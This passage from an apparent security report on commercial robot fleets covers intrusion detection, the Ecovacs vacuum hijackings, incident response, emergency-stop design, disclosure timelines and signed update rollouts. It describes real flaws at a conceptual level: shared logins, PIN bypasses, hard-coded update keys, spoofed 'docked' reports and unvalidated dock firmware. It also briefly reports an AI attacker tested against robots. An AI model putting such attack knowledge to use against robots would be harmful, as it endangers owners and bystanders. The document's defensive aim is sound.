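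Missing log entries are easier to detect than false ones. The robot can send a numbered entry every minute, even when nothing happens, and the server can raise an alarm if the numbers stop or skip. To avoid that alarm, an intruder has to keep sending false entries for as long as the intrusion lasts.

### Four detection rules

Servers can look for intrusions in these records as they arrive. The most useful check is probably a count of the robots each credential reaches. A customer's account covers a fixed list of robots, so a request for any other robot is suspicious even if the server refuses it. Sammy Azdoufal's tool found DJI devices at about 12 a second, so an alarm set at 20 robots would have gone off in about two seconds. The same alarm would also have caught the researcher who collected serial numbers from Shark's cloud.

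To detect a client that is reaching too many robots, the broker has to count the robots whose messages it delivers to each client. Counting requests isn't enough, because a single wildcard subscription can cover many robots. The service that sends orders to the whole fleet would exceed such a limit in normal use, so it needs a different rule, such as an alarm when its credential appears outside the maker's own network. No per-client limit will catch an attacker who steals a thousand credentials and uses each on one robot.

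A second check compares the sender of each command with the accounts that normally control that robot. It flags any unfamiliar account, including that of a new night manager. It misses an intruder who has stolen a familiar login, unless the network address or the time is unusual.

Movement that matches no issued task can reveal commands that bypassed the servers. The server compares each reported position with the robot's current job and allows for jobs that staff start on the touchscreen. Staff also push robots out of the way, so the server should ignore movements of a few metres. An intruder with root access can defeat this check by making the robot report that it is still in its dock.

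Robots often lose contact because of flat batteries, lifts and poor Wi-Fi. A lost connection deserves more attention if it happens just after a service login, or if other robots on the same Wi-Fi are still connected. If 300 robots in one city disconnect together, the operator should get one alarm for a probable network fault, and a person should still confirm the cause.

### How well detectors work in experiments

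Researchers have also trained software to recognise attacks without hand-written rules. Boone and Afghah (2025), in *Securing Swarms*, trained a detector on labelled attacks against an industrial water-tank system, then adapted it to the ROSPaCe dataset without using that dataset's labels. ROSPaCe contains about 30 million records from a passenger-monitoring system that runs on the robot software ROS 2. The detector caught 95.4% of the attacks, and 88.8% of the records it flagged were attacks. It classified 87.9% of all records correctly.

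Together, those numbers imply that the detector flagged roughly a third of the normal records as attacks. The overall score is high despite this because about 78% of ROSPaCe consists of attacks, whereas nearly all the traffic in a real fleet is legitimate. One comparison method scored higher, at 94.7%, but its other figures are possible only if it labelled practically every normal record an attack. The dataset's only attacks are network scanning and attempts to overload or crash the system, so it can't show how a detector would treat someone who steers a robot with a stolen login.

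Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025), in *ViSTR-GP*, used an overhead camera to check the joint angles reported by a factory robot arm. Their software estimates the angles from the video and compares them with the reported ones. They recorded ten normal cycles of an assembly task, each about 634 video frames long. They then lowered the arm's path by 0.2 to 5 centimetres and sent the detector recorded data from a normal cycle. Their method raised alarms earlier and more often than three simpler versions, most clearly for the smallest deviations.

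The alarm threshold in the experiment was set to flag 0.5% of normal frames, or about three false alarms per 21-second cycle. At 30 frames a second, an arm that worked continuously would produce 540 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to wait for several flagged frames in a row, which the experiment did not test. The approach also relies on a fixed camera and a repeated task, conditions that a warehouse could come close to meeting but a delivery robot on a pavement could not.

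The most careful treatment of false alarms comes from surgical robotics. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a research surgical robot, paired with measurements from separate, more precise sensors. All the recordings were of normal operation, so they added simulated attacks. A neural network scored overlapping 227-millisecond windows, and they measured the smallest deviation at which an attacked window would score higher than a clean one 90% of the time.

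When the attacker changed the reported joint position, the smallest detectable deviation at the tip of the instrument was 0.14 millimetres for a sudden jump and 1.3 millimetres for a gradual drift. The figure for drift exceeds the 1 millimetre that Zhang and colleagues take as the clinical limit. A monitor that scores each window separately makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would interrupt a surgeon about 16 times an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of false alarms in advance, no threshold worked for any type of attack they tried. The neural network's scores could rank suspicious windows above clean ones but were not a reliable basis for raising an alarm.

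The slower test compares two measurements over hours to catch gradual drift. An attacker can defeat it by altering both measurements consistently. This requires knowing the relationship between them only to within about 10%, which is possible from public data.

In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) set an AI attacker against a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii mower, with and without a defence system. With the defence, the attacker achieved 14% of its goals on the humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. The system flagged the intrusions in under 8 seconds on the humanoid and under 12 on the mower. Mayoral-Vilches calls the timings illustrative, and he founded the company that makes the system. The results include no false-alarm rate, so a buyer would need to ask how often the system interrupts a robot that nobody is attacking.

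Detection results from one type of robot may not carry over to another. The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* found no intrusion dataset made for four-legged robots and advises treating detection performance on them as unknown.

### Five false alarms a day

A detector with a false-alarm rate as low as one per 1,000 robot-days would still raise five false alarms a day in a fleet of 5,000 robots, or 1,825 a year. At 20 minutes each, investigating them would take 100 minutes a day. If the fleet has two real intrusions a year and the detector catches both, only about one alarm in 900 is real. After a few months, staff will probably start closing alarms without investigating them.

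This rate would be hard for the surgical monitor to meet. A robot that worked ten hours a day and made 15,850 decisions an hour could raise only one false alarm in about 160 million decisions. Frequent checks cause the same problem in any fleet. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), which tried to identify hostile robots by their movements, found that the more actions a normal robot performed, the more likely it was to do something that looked hostile. One remedy in the paper is to judge a robot by its average behaviour over a whole task, which also catches a robot that repeatedly stays just inside the limit.

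Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring two rules to trigger for the same robot on the same day. A rule that raises one false alarm per 100 robot-days produces 50 a day in a fleet of 5,000. If two such rules have independent errors, both will trigger falsely once per 10,000 robot-days, or once every two days across the fleet. In practice the figure will be higher, because a network fault can trigger several rules together. Requiring both rules also means missing intrusions that trigger only one, so a credential used to access other people's robots should raise an alarm by itself.

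### The 2024 Ecovacs intrusions

In May 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities, and the owners found out because the hackers chose to reveal themselves. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (AI Incident Database, 2024), a copy of a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes what happened to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota. He heard something like a broken-up radio signal from his vacuum, and the app showed that someone was using its live camera and remote control.

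Swenson assumed it was a glitch, changed his password and restarted the robot. Almost immediately it began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. On the same day, an intruder used a Deebot in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog. Five days later, a Deebot in El Paso began shouting slurs at night. Nobody has established how many robots the intruders accessed.

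A quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed, because researchers had already shown that an attacker could remotely turn off the warning sound the robot was supposed to play whenever someone watched through the camera. They had also shown that only the app checked the four-digit PIN for the camera and remote control, so an attacker could bypass it. Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but one of the researchers, Dennis Giese, told the ABC that the fix was insufficient.

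Ecovacs told Swenson that his account had probably been breached by credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. That could explain the login, but not how the intruder got past the PIN or why changing the password failed to lock the intruder out. The server may have left an old session open, or the intruder may have had another way in. A record of which login started the second session would have shown which. The company had some records, because it identified and blocked the intruder's internet address. Even so, a senior employee repeatedly told Swenson that he should have made a video.

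### What "no evidence of misuse" is worth

Ecovacs said it "found no evidence" that a breach of its own systems had exposed the accounts. Makers use similar wording after most disclosures, and its value depends on what they could have found. If there is a 20% chance that someone misused a flaw before the maker fixed it, and a search of complete logs would reveal misuse 95% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%, but if the maker kept no logs, the chance stays at 20%.

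Partial logs can be almost as weak. If the flaw existed for 18 months and the maker keeps logs for 30 days, an equally careful search lowers the chance of misuse only to about 19%, assuming the misuse was a single event that could have happened at any time. DJI attributed nearly all the unusual access to its Romo vacuums to researchers, so it evidently had some records. To judge that claim, an owner would need to know how far back the records went. A customer should also ask whether the logs recorded read access as well as commands, since someone who only watches a camera may send no commands.

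Operators can test a robot's logging before an incident. On a spare robot, a tester logs in, changes a setting, opens the case, presses the emergency stop and unplugs the network for ten minutes. The maker then has to produce the matching entries from its server. The tester should also ask the maker to delete one entry from a copy of the log and see whether the verification software reports the deletion.

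### Keeping logs from becoming surveillance

A log detailed enough to trace an intruder also shows when a nurse entered a ward or how long a cleaner rested. Video and maps reveal far more. Even a network address could help a stalker. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* notes that Azdoufal could estimate where Romo owners lived from their robots' network addresses.

Some makers have been careless with the data their robots collect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 humanoid sends sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. TechSpot reports that Energize Lab, which makes the talking Eiliko robots, stored photographs of children and short audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. Makers can also reuse recordings for other purposes. Ecovacs used photos and audio from its vacuums to train its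 AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024), though the company said it anonymised the data on the robot before uploading it.

The log entries that investigators need most are small. A robot that writes 1,000 entries of 300 bytes each day produces 300 kilobytes, while ten hours of video at 2 megabits a second takes 9 gigabytes, or 30,000 times as much. An operator can therefore keep security entries for a year or more, subject to any legal duty to keep them longer or delete them sooner. The operator can delete video after a few days unless someone reports an incident, but intrusions often come to light months later, when the footage that would have shown what the intruder saw is gone.

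Storing records separately limits the damage if someone steals one set. The security log can refer to staff by code, with the list of names kept in another system that has its own credentials. Video should be stored apart from both. Investigators should need a second person's approval to open it, and the system should log each viewing. The operator should also promise staff in writing not to use the records to measure their work. Otherwise, staff may cover cameras and share logins, which makes the log unreliable as evidence.

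Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the links after it, so operators who may need to delete personal data usually store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. They can then erase the text and leave the chain intact. They must also add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and erase that number with the text. Otherwise, someone could hash every employee's name and see which hash matches the one in the chain.

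## Stopping an attack in progress

Suppose an alarm wakes a fleet's duty engineer at 02:25. Someone has used T88, a technician's service account, to access restaurant robot 0417, raise its speed limit from 1 to 2 metres per second and restart it. The technician was asleep and had not logged in.

### The first day, in order

1. Make the people nearby safe. The engineer phones the restaurant instead of trusting the app, because the intruder may control what the app shows. The night cleaner presses the robot's red button and keeps everyone away. If the robot still moves, the cleaner leaves the room and shuts the door. Safety comes before evidence, so if pulling out the battery is the only way to stop the robot, someone should do that once they can reach it safely.
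2. Isolate the robot without wiping it. The engineer blocks it on the restaurant's router and suspends its mobile connection, but leaves the computer on, because a malicious program that runs only in memory disappears when the power goes. A factory reset would erase the traces and might not remove the intruder. If the attack can spread by Bluetooth, staff move other robots out of range. The engineer also stops the servers from deleting old logs on schedule.
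3. Find out whether the fault is in that unit or shared. A stolen owner's password or an opened case points to one robot, while a common password or a missing ownership check points to all of them. T88 can open many robots, so the engineer lists every robot it reached that month and searches for the intruder's network address under other accounts. If the answer is still unclear after an hour or so, it is safer to assume that the fault is shared.
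4. Cut the shared path on the server. Here that means turning off remote service logins for the whole fleet. Restaurant orders can continue if the logs show nothing wrong with them.
5. Revoke credentials. The engineer cancels T88, closes its open sessions and replaces everything stored on robot 0417, including the restaurant's Wi-Fi password. Replacing secrets before closing the path could hand the new ones to the intruder. A single stolen account is different, and the engineer should cancel it as soon as step 3 identifies it.
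6. Tell operators what to do. The first message should go out that morning, even if nobody knows the cause yet. It names the affected models, says whether to stop using them, warns against factory resets and gives the time of the next message. The maker should post the same text on its website, because an attacker could send a forged warning. Legal deadlines for notifying authorities run separately.

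Step 3 is the step most likely to give false reassurance. *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Shark's permissions differed between models, and that the researcher tokay0 inferred SharkNinja had corrected them for newer vacuums but left the old certificates unchanged. An engineer who examined only the newer model would have found nothing wrong. Amazon's cloud service has an automatic audit that flags this kind of permission as critical, and a maker that uses the service can run it during the incident.

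Step 4 can also disable more than the engineer expects. DJI's vacuums shared their servers with several thousand portable power stations (Sims, 2026, *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*). Before any incident, a maker needs a written list of what depends on each server function and who may switch that function off at night.

### What the red button has to do

Whether the cleaner's press on the button works depends on the wiring. On a well-designed robot, current reaches the motors only under this condition:

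motor power = button released AND bumper clear AND speed within limit AND computer asks to move

The robot's power runs through separate switches in series, so any one of them can cut the power and none can restore it alone. An intruder with root access controls only the last switch, and so can halt the robot but cannot drive it while someone holds the stop button down. The button should open two separate wires that normally carry current, so that a broken wire also stops the robot. Yarbo's mower seems to lack this wiring, if Andreas Makris is right about its button.

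A separate safety controller, a small computer with its own wheel sensors and no network connection, should enforce the speed and force limits. The change T88 made shows why this matters. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 60-kilogram robot has 30 joules at 1 metre per second and 120 at 2. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance grows from half a metre to two metres. A safety controller set to 1.2 metres per second would cut the power at that speed, even if the main computer commanded a higher one. The controller limits force by capping the motor current, because torque rises with current.

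The protection disappears if the main computer can rewrite the controller's limits, so changing them should require a cable and a key switch on the robot.

Restarting the robot should also require a person. Releasing the stop button must not set the robot moving. Someone should check the area around it and press a separate reset button on its body, and the robot should then wait for a new order instead of resuming the old one. No network message should be able to reset the robot.

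Cutting the power is not safe for every machine. A two-legged robot falls over without power, so it needs a second or two to crouch before a timer cuts the current. Bystanders should stand clear in case the software controlling the crouch is compromised. A robot on a ramp needs spring-loaded brakes that engage when it loses power. A mower's blades keep turning for several seconds, so they need their own brake.

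An engineer can test an emergency stop by lifting the robot's wheels off the floor, pressing the button and trying to turn the motors from the main computer with root access. If a wheel moves, the button only sends a request to the software.

### Stopping the whole fleet or leaving it running

Once the fault appears to be shared across the fleet, the engineer has to decide whether to stop thousands of robots that are behaving normally. Stopping them makes sense if the intruder can move robots or run system commands, the robots lack independent speed limits, and people can take over the work. Leaving them running makes sense if the intruder could only read data, if the server has already closed the path the intruder used, or if a halted robot would itself put someone in danger. The right choice differs from site to site.

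Restaurants should usually stop their robots during an attack. Waiters can carry plates, staff can push a halted robot aside, and the people nearby include children and customers holding hot drinks. Restarting is easy because staff are there to press the reset button. The total loss will be noticeable for a large chain such as Skylark, which has more than 7,000 restaurants and was one of the customers that BobDaHacker warned about Pudu's robots, but each restaurant will only have slower service. If the fault exposes only job histories, the chain can keep its robots running until the server is fixed.

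Hospitals have a harder choice because their robots may be carrying medicines. Stopping every robot can leave drugs locked in a drawer far from the patient or block a corridor needed for moving beds. Leaving them running is also dangerous, because patients may be unable to step out of the way and a disinfection robot can harm people without touching them. If the intruder has moved even one robot, the hospital should stop them all and send porters to empty the drawers, starting with the most urgent loads. If there is no sign of interference with movement, each robot can finish its current trip and park, and staff can take over the next one. The hospital should check beforehand that it has enough porters for this at night. If it doesn't, it may be safer to keep a few medicine robots working on a closed network, each accompanied by a member of staff.

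Delivery robots on the street are the hardest to stop safely, because no company staff are nearby and a robot that halts immediately may block a crossing or wheelchair ramp. Robots with no sign of compromise should drive to the nearest safe spot and stop, and those in the depot should stay there. A robot the intruder has accessed can't be trusted to park itself, so it should halt where it is, and the operator should call the police or road authority if it blocks traffic. Ten workers who each need 20 minutes per robot would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to collect 200, and meanwhile anyone can reach the ports of a robot left on the pavement.

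An attacker may also want the fleet to stop. BobDaHacker imagined someone cancelling every job on Pudu's robots and displaying a ransom demand on their screens. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the open administration page on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 accepted an emergency stop command, so an intruder could have immobilised a patrol before entering the site. Requiring a person at the machine to restart it protects bystanders but makes this attack more expensive for the victim. If one forged message stopped 5,000 robots at 1,000 unstaffed sites, someone would have to visit all 1,000 sites to restart them.

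Any authorized person should be able to stop one robot, but stopping the whole fleet should require a separate credential and approval from two people. A fleet-wide stop should go out one region at a time, so that a mistaken or forged command does not reach every robot. If the intruder may control the message broker, the engineer can't rely on it to deliver the command, or on the robots' reports that they have stopped, and has to phone the sites.

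Some makers could avoid relying on a stop command by giving each robot a signed permit to move that expires after, say, 15 minutes. To halt the fleet, the maker stops issuing permits, and each robot parks when its permit runs out. An intruder can't extend a permit without the signing key. However, an intruder with root access can make the main computer ignore an expired permit, unless the safety controller does the checking. Any server failure longer than 15 minutes also stops the fleet.

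### Why server fixes come first

A change on the server protects every robot that depends on it, even if its owner never reads the warning. Yarbo had disabled its remote support tunnels by 8 May 2026, the day after Makris published. Three days later, new firmware had reached the first 1,000 robots, according to Hollister. Makris was tracking more than 11,000, so the firmware had reached at most about 9% of them.

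SharkNinja could likewise fix the vacuums' permissions in its Amazon account, where a maker can publish a corrected version and make it the default for every certificate that uses them. Until SharkNinja did, owners could protect themselves only by disconnecting the vacuum from Wi-Fi and losing the app, the schedule and the maps.

A maker still has to apply the change to every server, which DJI managed only at its second attempt.

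Server fixes also make later repairs safer. In its statement, Yarbo told owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them briefly for the firmware update. If the tunnel had still been open, reconnecting would have exposed each robot while it waited for the download. In an undated follow-up, Yarbo (2026) reported that it had revoked the tunnel's old shared credentials and disabled the server connections behind them, and that an update takes about 30 minutes.

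A server fix does not remove software that an intruder has already planted, which can connect directly to the attacker's computer without using the maker's servers. SharkNinja's assurance that it had fixed the vulnerability is therefore credible for the route into the vacuums, but would not cover a vacuum that someone had already broken into. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

The server also cannot block an attacker who stands near the robot and connects through Bluetooth, the local Wi-Fi or a maintenance port. The attacker might use a key obtained before the fix, as could happen with Unitree's robots.

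Stopping an attack also does not bring back data that has already left the server. Olivier (2026) reports in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* that researchers found 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, a maker of robot mowers. Some allowed remote control of a mower, and an attacker could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts. Fixing such a flaw does not change a leaked password, so the maker has to tell owners exactly what to replace.

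### From report to fix

The four best-documented cases differ widely in speed, although the main repair in each was on the maker's servers.

| Maker | First report | Details became public | Main repair | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | Late January 2026, by its own staff | February 2026 | 8 February, completed 10 February | About two weeks |
| Pudu | 12 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | By 29 August | 17 days at most |
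| Shark | 1 March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 141 days |
| Yarbo | 12 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Tunnels off by 8 May; date of the broker repair unclear | 26 days for the tunnels |

The starting dates are not equally reliable. DJI supplied its own, and Sammy Azdoufal doubts that the company found the fault before he did. DJI responded to his report within 24 hours, according to Galaxus. By late February, DJI had fixed a separate flaw that allowed the camera's PIN to be bypassed, and it confirmed paying a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

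Yarbo's end date is the least well supported, because CISA's June record still listed the broker repair as pending. Yarbo later announced that the key improvements were complete, but that is the company's own assessment.

Shark's repair was among the simplest and took the longest. According to tokay0's account in The Hacker News, he sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March, and the company acknowledged them the next day. On 27 April it said the report was under review. On 3 July it promised to name a completion date within a week, but no message came. It also questioned whether the flaw deserved a CVE. Testing a stricter rule on a large fleet takes time, but four months seems hard to justify.

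### Whether publicity speeds repair

The SharkNinja and Yarbo cases support the idea that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair, but neither is conclusive. SharkNinja had the report for 134 days before publication and fixed the flaw 7 days after it. Yarbo left its tunnels open for 25 days before publication and closed them within about a day afterwards. SharkNinja had promised a repair date just before publication, so the repair may already have been close. Yarbo told The Verge on 7 May that it had already developed a fix for one of the other faults.

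The Pudu case counts against the claim that customer pressure makes vendors respond, though BobDaHacker first offered it as the clearest example. The researcher wrote to Pudu's customers, Pudu replied within 48 hours, and the researcher concluded that the threat to revenue had worked. Pudu later said that the first emails had gone astray and the report had arrived through other channels, which also fits the dates. Those channels may have been the customers, who would then have helped by passing on a message. They may equally have been the emails that BobDaHacker sent to more than 50 Pudu staff on 21 August, in which case customer pressure made no difference. Only Pudu's word supports its account, but the researcher accepted it.

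DJI installed its first patch before The Verge's article appeared, but the reporter's questions later showed that the company was wrong to say it had finished patching.

In 2026 Unitree fixed a cloud flaw before Laflamme published, and it paid him $6,700 in rewards, but its 2025 Bluetooth flaw was still open 17 days after disclosure. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 also has no listed fix, even after publication.

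These cases are also a skewed sample, because researchers tend to go public when a maker is slow, and quiet repairs rarely make the news. At most, the cases suggest that publicity helps when a maker already has the report, can fix the fault on its own servers and has not treated it as urgent. Publicity does little for a report that never arrived or a fault that needs months of engineering.

### Publishing before a fix exists

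The best argument for early publication is that owners must know about a flaw to protect themselves, for example by unplugging a vacuum or taking a mower offline. Waiting is also risky because someone else may already have found the flaw. A hobbyist with an AI coding tool can find one by accident. Azdoufal told The Verge that following the usual rules would probably have left the DJI fault open for much longer.

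Private reporting can also continue indefinitely. SharkNinja's policy asks researchers to stay silent until the company confirms a fix or gives written permission, so the company alone decides when the silence ends. In a case outside robotics, the maker of a Lorex home camera received a report in July 2025 and was still working on the fix in June 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) (Pwn2Own) Lorex 2K Indoor Wi-Fi Security Camera CDeviceOperator Format String* (2026). The group published exactly a year after its report.

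The argument against publishing flaws is that attackers read the same reports and often act faster than owners. In April 2026, attackers exploited three flaws in Microsoft's Defender security software after a researcher released working attack code together with a public complaint (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *The disclosure window is officially a myth. Just ask Microsoft*). Microsoft can at least send an update to computers whose users expect one every month. A robot's owner may never hear of the flaw, and the robot may have blades that could injure someone.

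Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by treating the warning to owners and the publication of the attack method as separate decisions. The Verge described DJI's exposure but withheld its worst remaining flaw. Tokay0 explained how the Shark attack worked but withheld his scripts, which slows down unskilled attackers but does little against skilled ones. A researcher whose report is denied, as Makris's was, has good reason to warn owners at once, naming the models and advising owners to disconnect them. The method can wait until the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes. CyberInsider (2026) calls 90 days the standard period. That is generous for a permission the maker can correct on its own servers, but may be too short for a fault it can repair only by updating every robot.

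## Updating every robot after a compromise

A maker can correct a permission on its servers without involving owners, but a flaw in the robots' own software takes longer to fix because every robot needs an update. Makers usually send updates over the air, through the robot's ordinary network connection, which may be the connection the intruder used, so each robot has to check where the update came from. The maker also has to find out which robots never received it.

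### From build to health check

A sound update goes through nine steps:

1. Build the release. Engineers compile it on a machine that does nothing else, and a script searches the result for old shared passwords and hidden logins. Without that search, an update can undo an earlier repair, as Yarbo's updates did by restoring the shared root password.
2. Sign it. Release staff sign the package's fingerprint together with the robot model and version number, so that nobody can pass off one model's software as another's.
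3. Publish it. The maker copies the package to its download servers and adds it to a signed list of current versions.
4. Download it. The robot fetches the package in pieces while it works, and resumes after a lost connection.
5. Verify it. The robot checks the signature, model, version and fingerprint. It must check the copy it is about to install, because a malicious program could swap the file after an earlier check.
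6. Install it to a spare partition. The robot's storage holds two complete copies of the system, and the update overwrites the idle one. A power cut at this point damages only the spare.
7. Restart while parked and charged. The robot waits until it is in its dock with no job, its motors off and enough battery to finish. A restart halfway across a road would leave it stuck there.
8. Check its health. The new system has to read its sensors, get a reply from the safety controller and log in to the message broker with its own credential.
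9. Keep it or roll back. If the robot passes, it marks the new copy as good. If it has not passed after, say, three starts, the startup program loads the old copy again.

If the download records show a robot fetching the same version every night, it is probably installing the update, failing the health check and rolling back. A working update can also fail the check if the site's Wi-Fi is down during the restart, because the robot can't reach the broker. The robot should therefore keep trying to connect for a few hours before it rolls back.

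Rolling back also helps attackers, because the old copy still has the flaw that the update fixes. They can force a rollback by making the health check fail, or they can reinstall an old but genuine package. The counter that secure boot checks prevents this if it tracks a security number, separate from the version number, that the maker raises whenever a release fixes a flaw.

Suppose robot 0417 runs a release with security number 7 and installs one with number 8. It accepts both during the health check. Once the new release has run properly for a day, the robot raises its security counter to 8 and never again starts a release with number 7. If another fault turns up a week later, the maker can't return the robots to the old release and has to issue a third one that combines the old features with the security repair.

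### Splitting the signing keys

Some makers use one signing key for everything and keep it on the update server so that releases can go out automatically. An intruder on that server can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, limits the damage by dividing the signing between four roles.

| Role | What its key signs | Where the key stays | What a thief can do with that key alone |
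|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Several keys, offline, with different people | Nothing, if robots require signatures from three of five |
| Targets | The fingerprint and version of each genuine package | Offline, for use only at release | Sign a harmful package, but not put it on the current list |
| Snapshot | The list of current release files, with their fingerprints | A server | Little without the timestamp key |
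| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that the list is the newest one | The update server | Hide new releases until older signatures expire |

The timestamp guards against an attacker who withholds updates. Someone who controls a hotel's network could answer a robot's requests with last month's genuine list, so the robot never detects that a repair is available. With TUF, the robot detects within a day or so that the timestamp has expired and can raise an alarm, provided its clock is right.

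Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which, like robots, contain many small computers from different suppliers. It keeps two sets of signed lists. Staff use offline keys to sign the set that covers every genuine package. A server called the director automatically signs the other set, which assigns packages to each vehicle. The vehicle installs only software that appears in both. In a robot fleet, an intruder who took over the director could hold back robot 0417's update or assign it the wrong genuine package, but couldn't introduce software that staff hadn't listed. The robot's permanent counter would block old packages with known flaws.

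If someone steals the targets key, the maker should stop publishing and call in the root key holders. Three of the five sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key. Robots accept the file because they already trust the holders' root keys. The maker then has to check whether any robot installed a package that the maker's staff did not build.

A maker with a single signing key is much worse off if that key is stolen, because it has to send the replacement key in an update signed with the stolen one. The thief can send such an update first, containing their own key, and lock the maker out. The maker can replace a stolen secure-boot key only if the factory also burned the fingerprint of a spare key into the processor.

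### Unitree's encrypted packages

A signature shows who produced an update. Some makers rely on encryption for this, but encryption only hides the contents. A robot that decrypts its own updates has to contain the decryption key, and with the usual kind of cipher the same key also encrypts. Anyone who extracts it can open a package, alter it and encrypt it again, and the robot will accept the result. A robot that checks signatures holds only the maker's public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one, so extracting it doesn't help an attacker forge an update.

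According to NVD (2026), the encryption on Unitree's update packages depended on key material that an attacker could obtain. The attacker could then alter an update, and a robot might trust it. The flaw, CVE-2026-1442, appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. INCIBE classes it as a hard-coded key and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

When the record came out, nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered package onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. The more likely victims were people who bought second-hand robots and owners who installed a modified version someone offered them. NVD's list of affected products includes seven versions of the four-legged Go1 and Go2 but no humanoids, although the description covers the whole range. An operator whose scanning software relies on the list would get no warning about the humanoid G1.

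A buyer can test for the fault by asking the maker for a harmless package that is correctly encrypted but has no valid signature. The robot should refuse to install it. Encryption still makes the software harder for rivals to copy, but also harder for outside researchers to inspect.

### The unprotected dock

A robot can check its own updates properly and still pass unchecked software to another machine. CISA describes this fault in four models and three series of Ecovacs vacuums, which send updates to their base stations over a Wi-Fi link. The base stations did not validate the updates they received. Anyone could easily work out the link's Wi-Fi password and second encryption key from the vacuum's serial number, which appears on labels and boxes.

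CISA scored each of the weak keys at 5.3 and the missing validation at 8.6. The missing validation deserves the higher score because an attacker on the link could not have installed anything if the base station had checked a signature, whereas a stronger link would still have let a compromised vacuum infect its own dock. When the vacuum first docks, the two devices could also agree on a random key through the charging contacts, where a neighbour's radio can't interfere.

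Software that an intruder has planted in the dock remains after the owner reinstalls the vacuum, so a repair has to cover both the dock and the vacuum. It also has to cover motor controllers and battery boards that accept software from the main computer. Under Uptane, even the smallest of these components checks a signature for itself.

CISA published the advisory on 15 May 2025, and Ecovacs had updates for every affected model by 10 July, 56 days later.

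### Staging an update to 10,000 robots

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. Even customers who had chosen to delay new software versions received it, because CrowdStrike classed the file as threat data. Robot makers should therefore release new maps, settings and AI models as cautiously as new software versions.

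In a staged rollout, the maker updates a small group first and widens it only if those robots stay healthy. If a faulty update disables a fraction p of robots at random, the chance that a first group of n robots contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An update that disables 0.5% of robots would disable about 50 in a fleet of 10,000. If the maker updates 100 robots first, the chance that the update disables at least one of them is 39%. With 600 robots, the chance is 95%. But robots also drop out for ordinary reasons, so the maker may wait for a second failure before reacting. A group of 600 has only an 80% chance of producing at least two failures, and a 95% chance requires about 950 robots.

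Meanwhile, every robot outside the group keeps the flaw. A schedule for 10,000 robots might look like this:

| Robots updated so far | Wait before the next group | Chance of at least one failure so far | Extra exposure for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 hours | 39% | 9,900 × 6 = 59,400 robot-hours |
| 600 | 24 hours | 95% | 9,400 × 24 = 225,600 robot-hours |
| 3,000 | 12 hours | Over 99.9% | 7,000 × 12 = 84,000 robot-hours |
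| 10,000 | None | – | None |

The last 7,000 robots wait 42 hours, and the extra exposure across the fleet comes to 369,000 robot-hours. If attackers break into 1 in 10,000 unrepaired robots each hour, the wait lets them into about 37 more. Stopping a faulty update after 600 robots saves about 47 of the 50 it would have disabled. If one in ten updates has a fault of this size, the schedule saves fewer than five robots per update on average and loses about 37 to attackers. A robot under an attacker's control is also worse than one that won't start.

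On those figures, the maker should wait six hours after updating the first 100 robots and then update the rest, losing about six robots. A fault that disables 0.5% of robots often won't appear in a group of 100, but one that disables 5% will appear with a probability of 99.4%, and one that disables every robot will appear immediately. The long schedule makes sense if the maker has already closed the attackers' route on its servers, because few robots are then at risk during the wait.

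Assuming a steady rate of break-ins is optimistic. CISA judged that an attacker could automate the exploitation of Yarbo's shared broker login. A script might reach every robot before the first group had finished restarting. No rollout would be fast enough in that case, so the server fix has to come first.

The formula also assumes that failures occur at random, but in practice they tend to cluster in one hardware version or region. A first group of the maker's own employees, all with new robots, may contain no units from the older batch that the update breaks. The maker should draw the group from every model and production batch, and include some sites with poor Wi-Fi.

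Yarbo was already updating its robots in batches before the security scandal. On 17 June 2025 it began sending out firmware 3.9.10 in four batches, but it found a rare bug partway through, stopped, and spent about a week on a correction. From 1 July it sent the corrected version first to owners who had not yet received the faulty one, so they avoided the bug. Owners who already had the faulty version got the correction last.

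In May 2026, owners complained on the company's forum that their robots were driving into no-go zones after an update. One said his had chewed up two garden lights and half of a flower bed. The robots still started, connected and mowed, so a health check that detects only crashes would have passed them. The maker also has to compare where updated robots drive with where they are allowed to drive.

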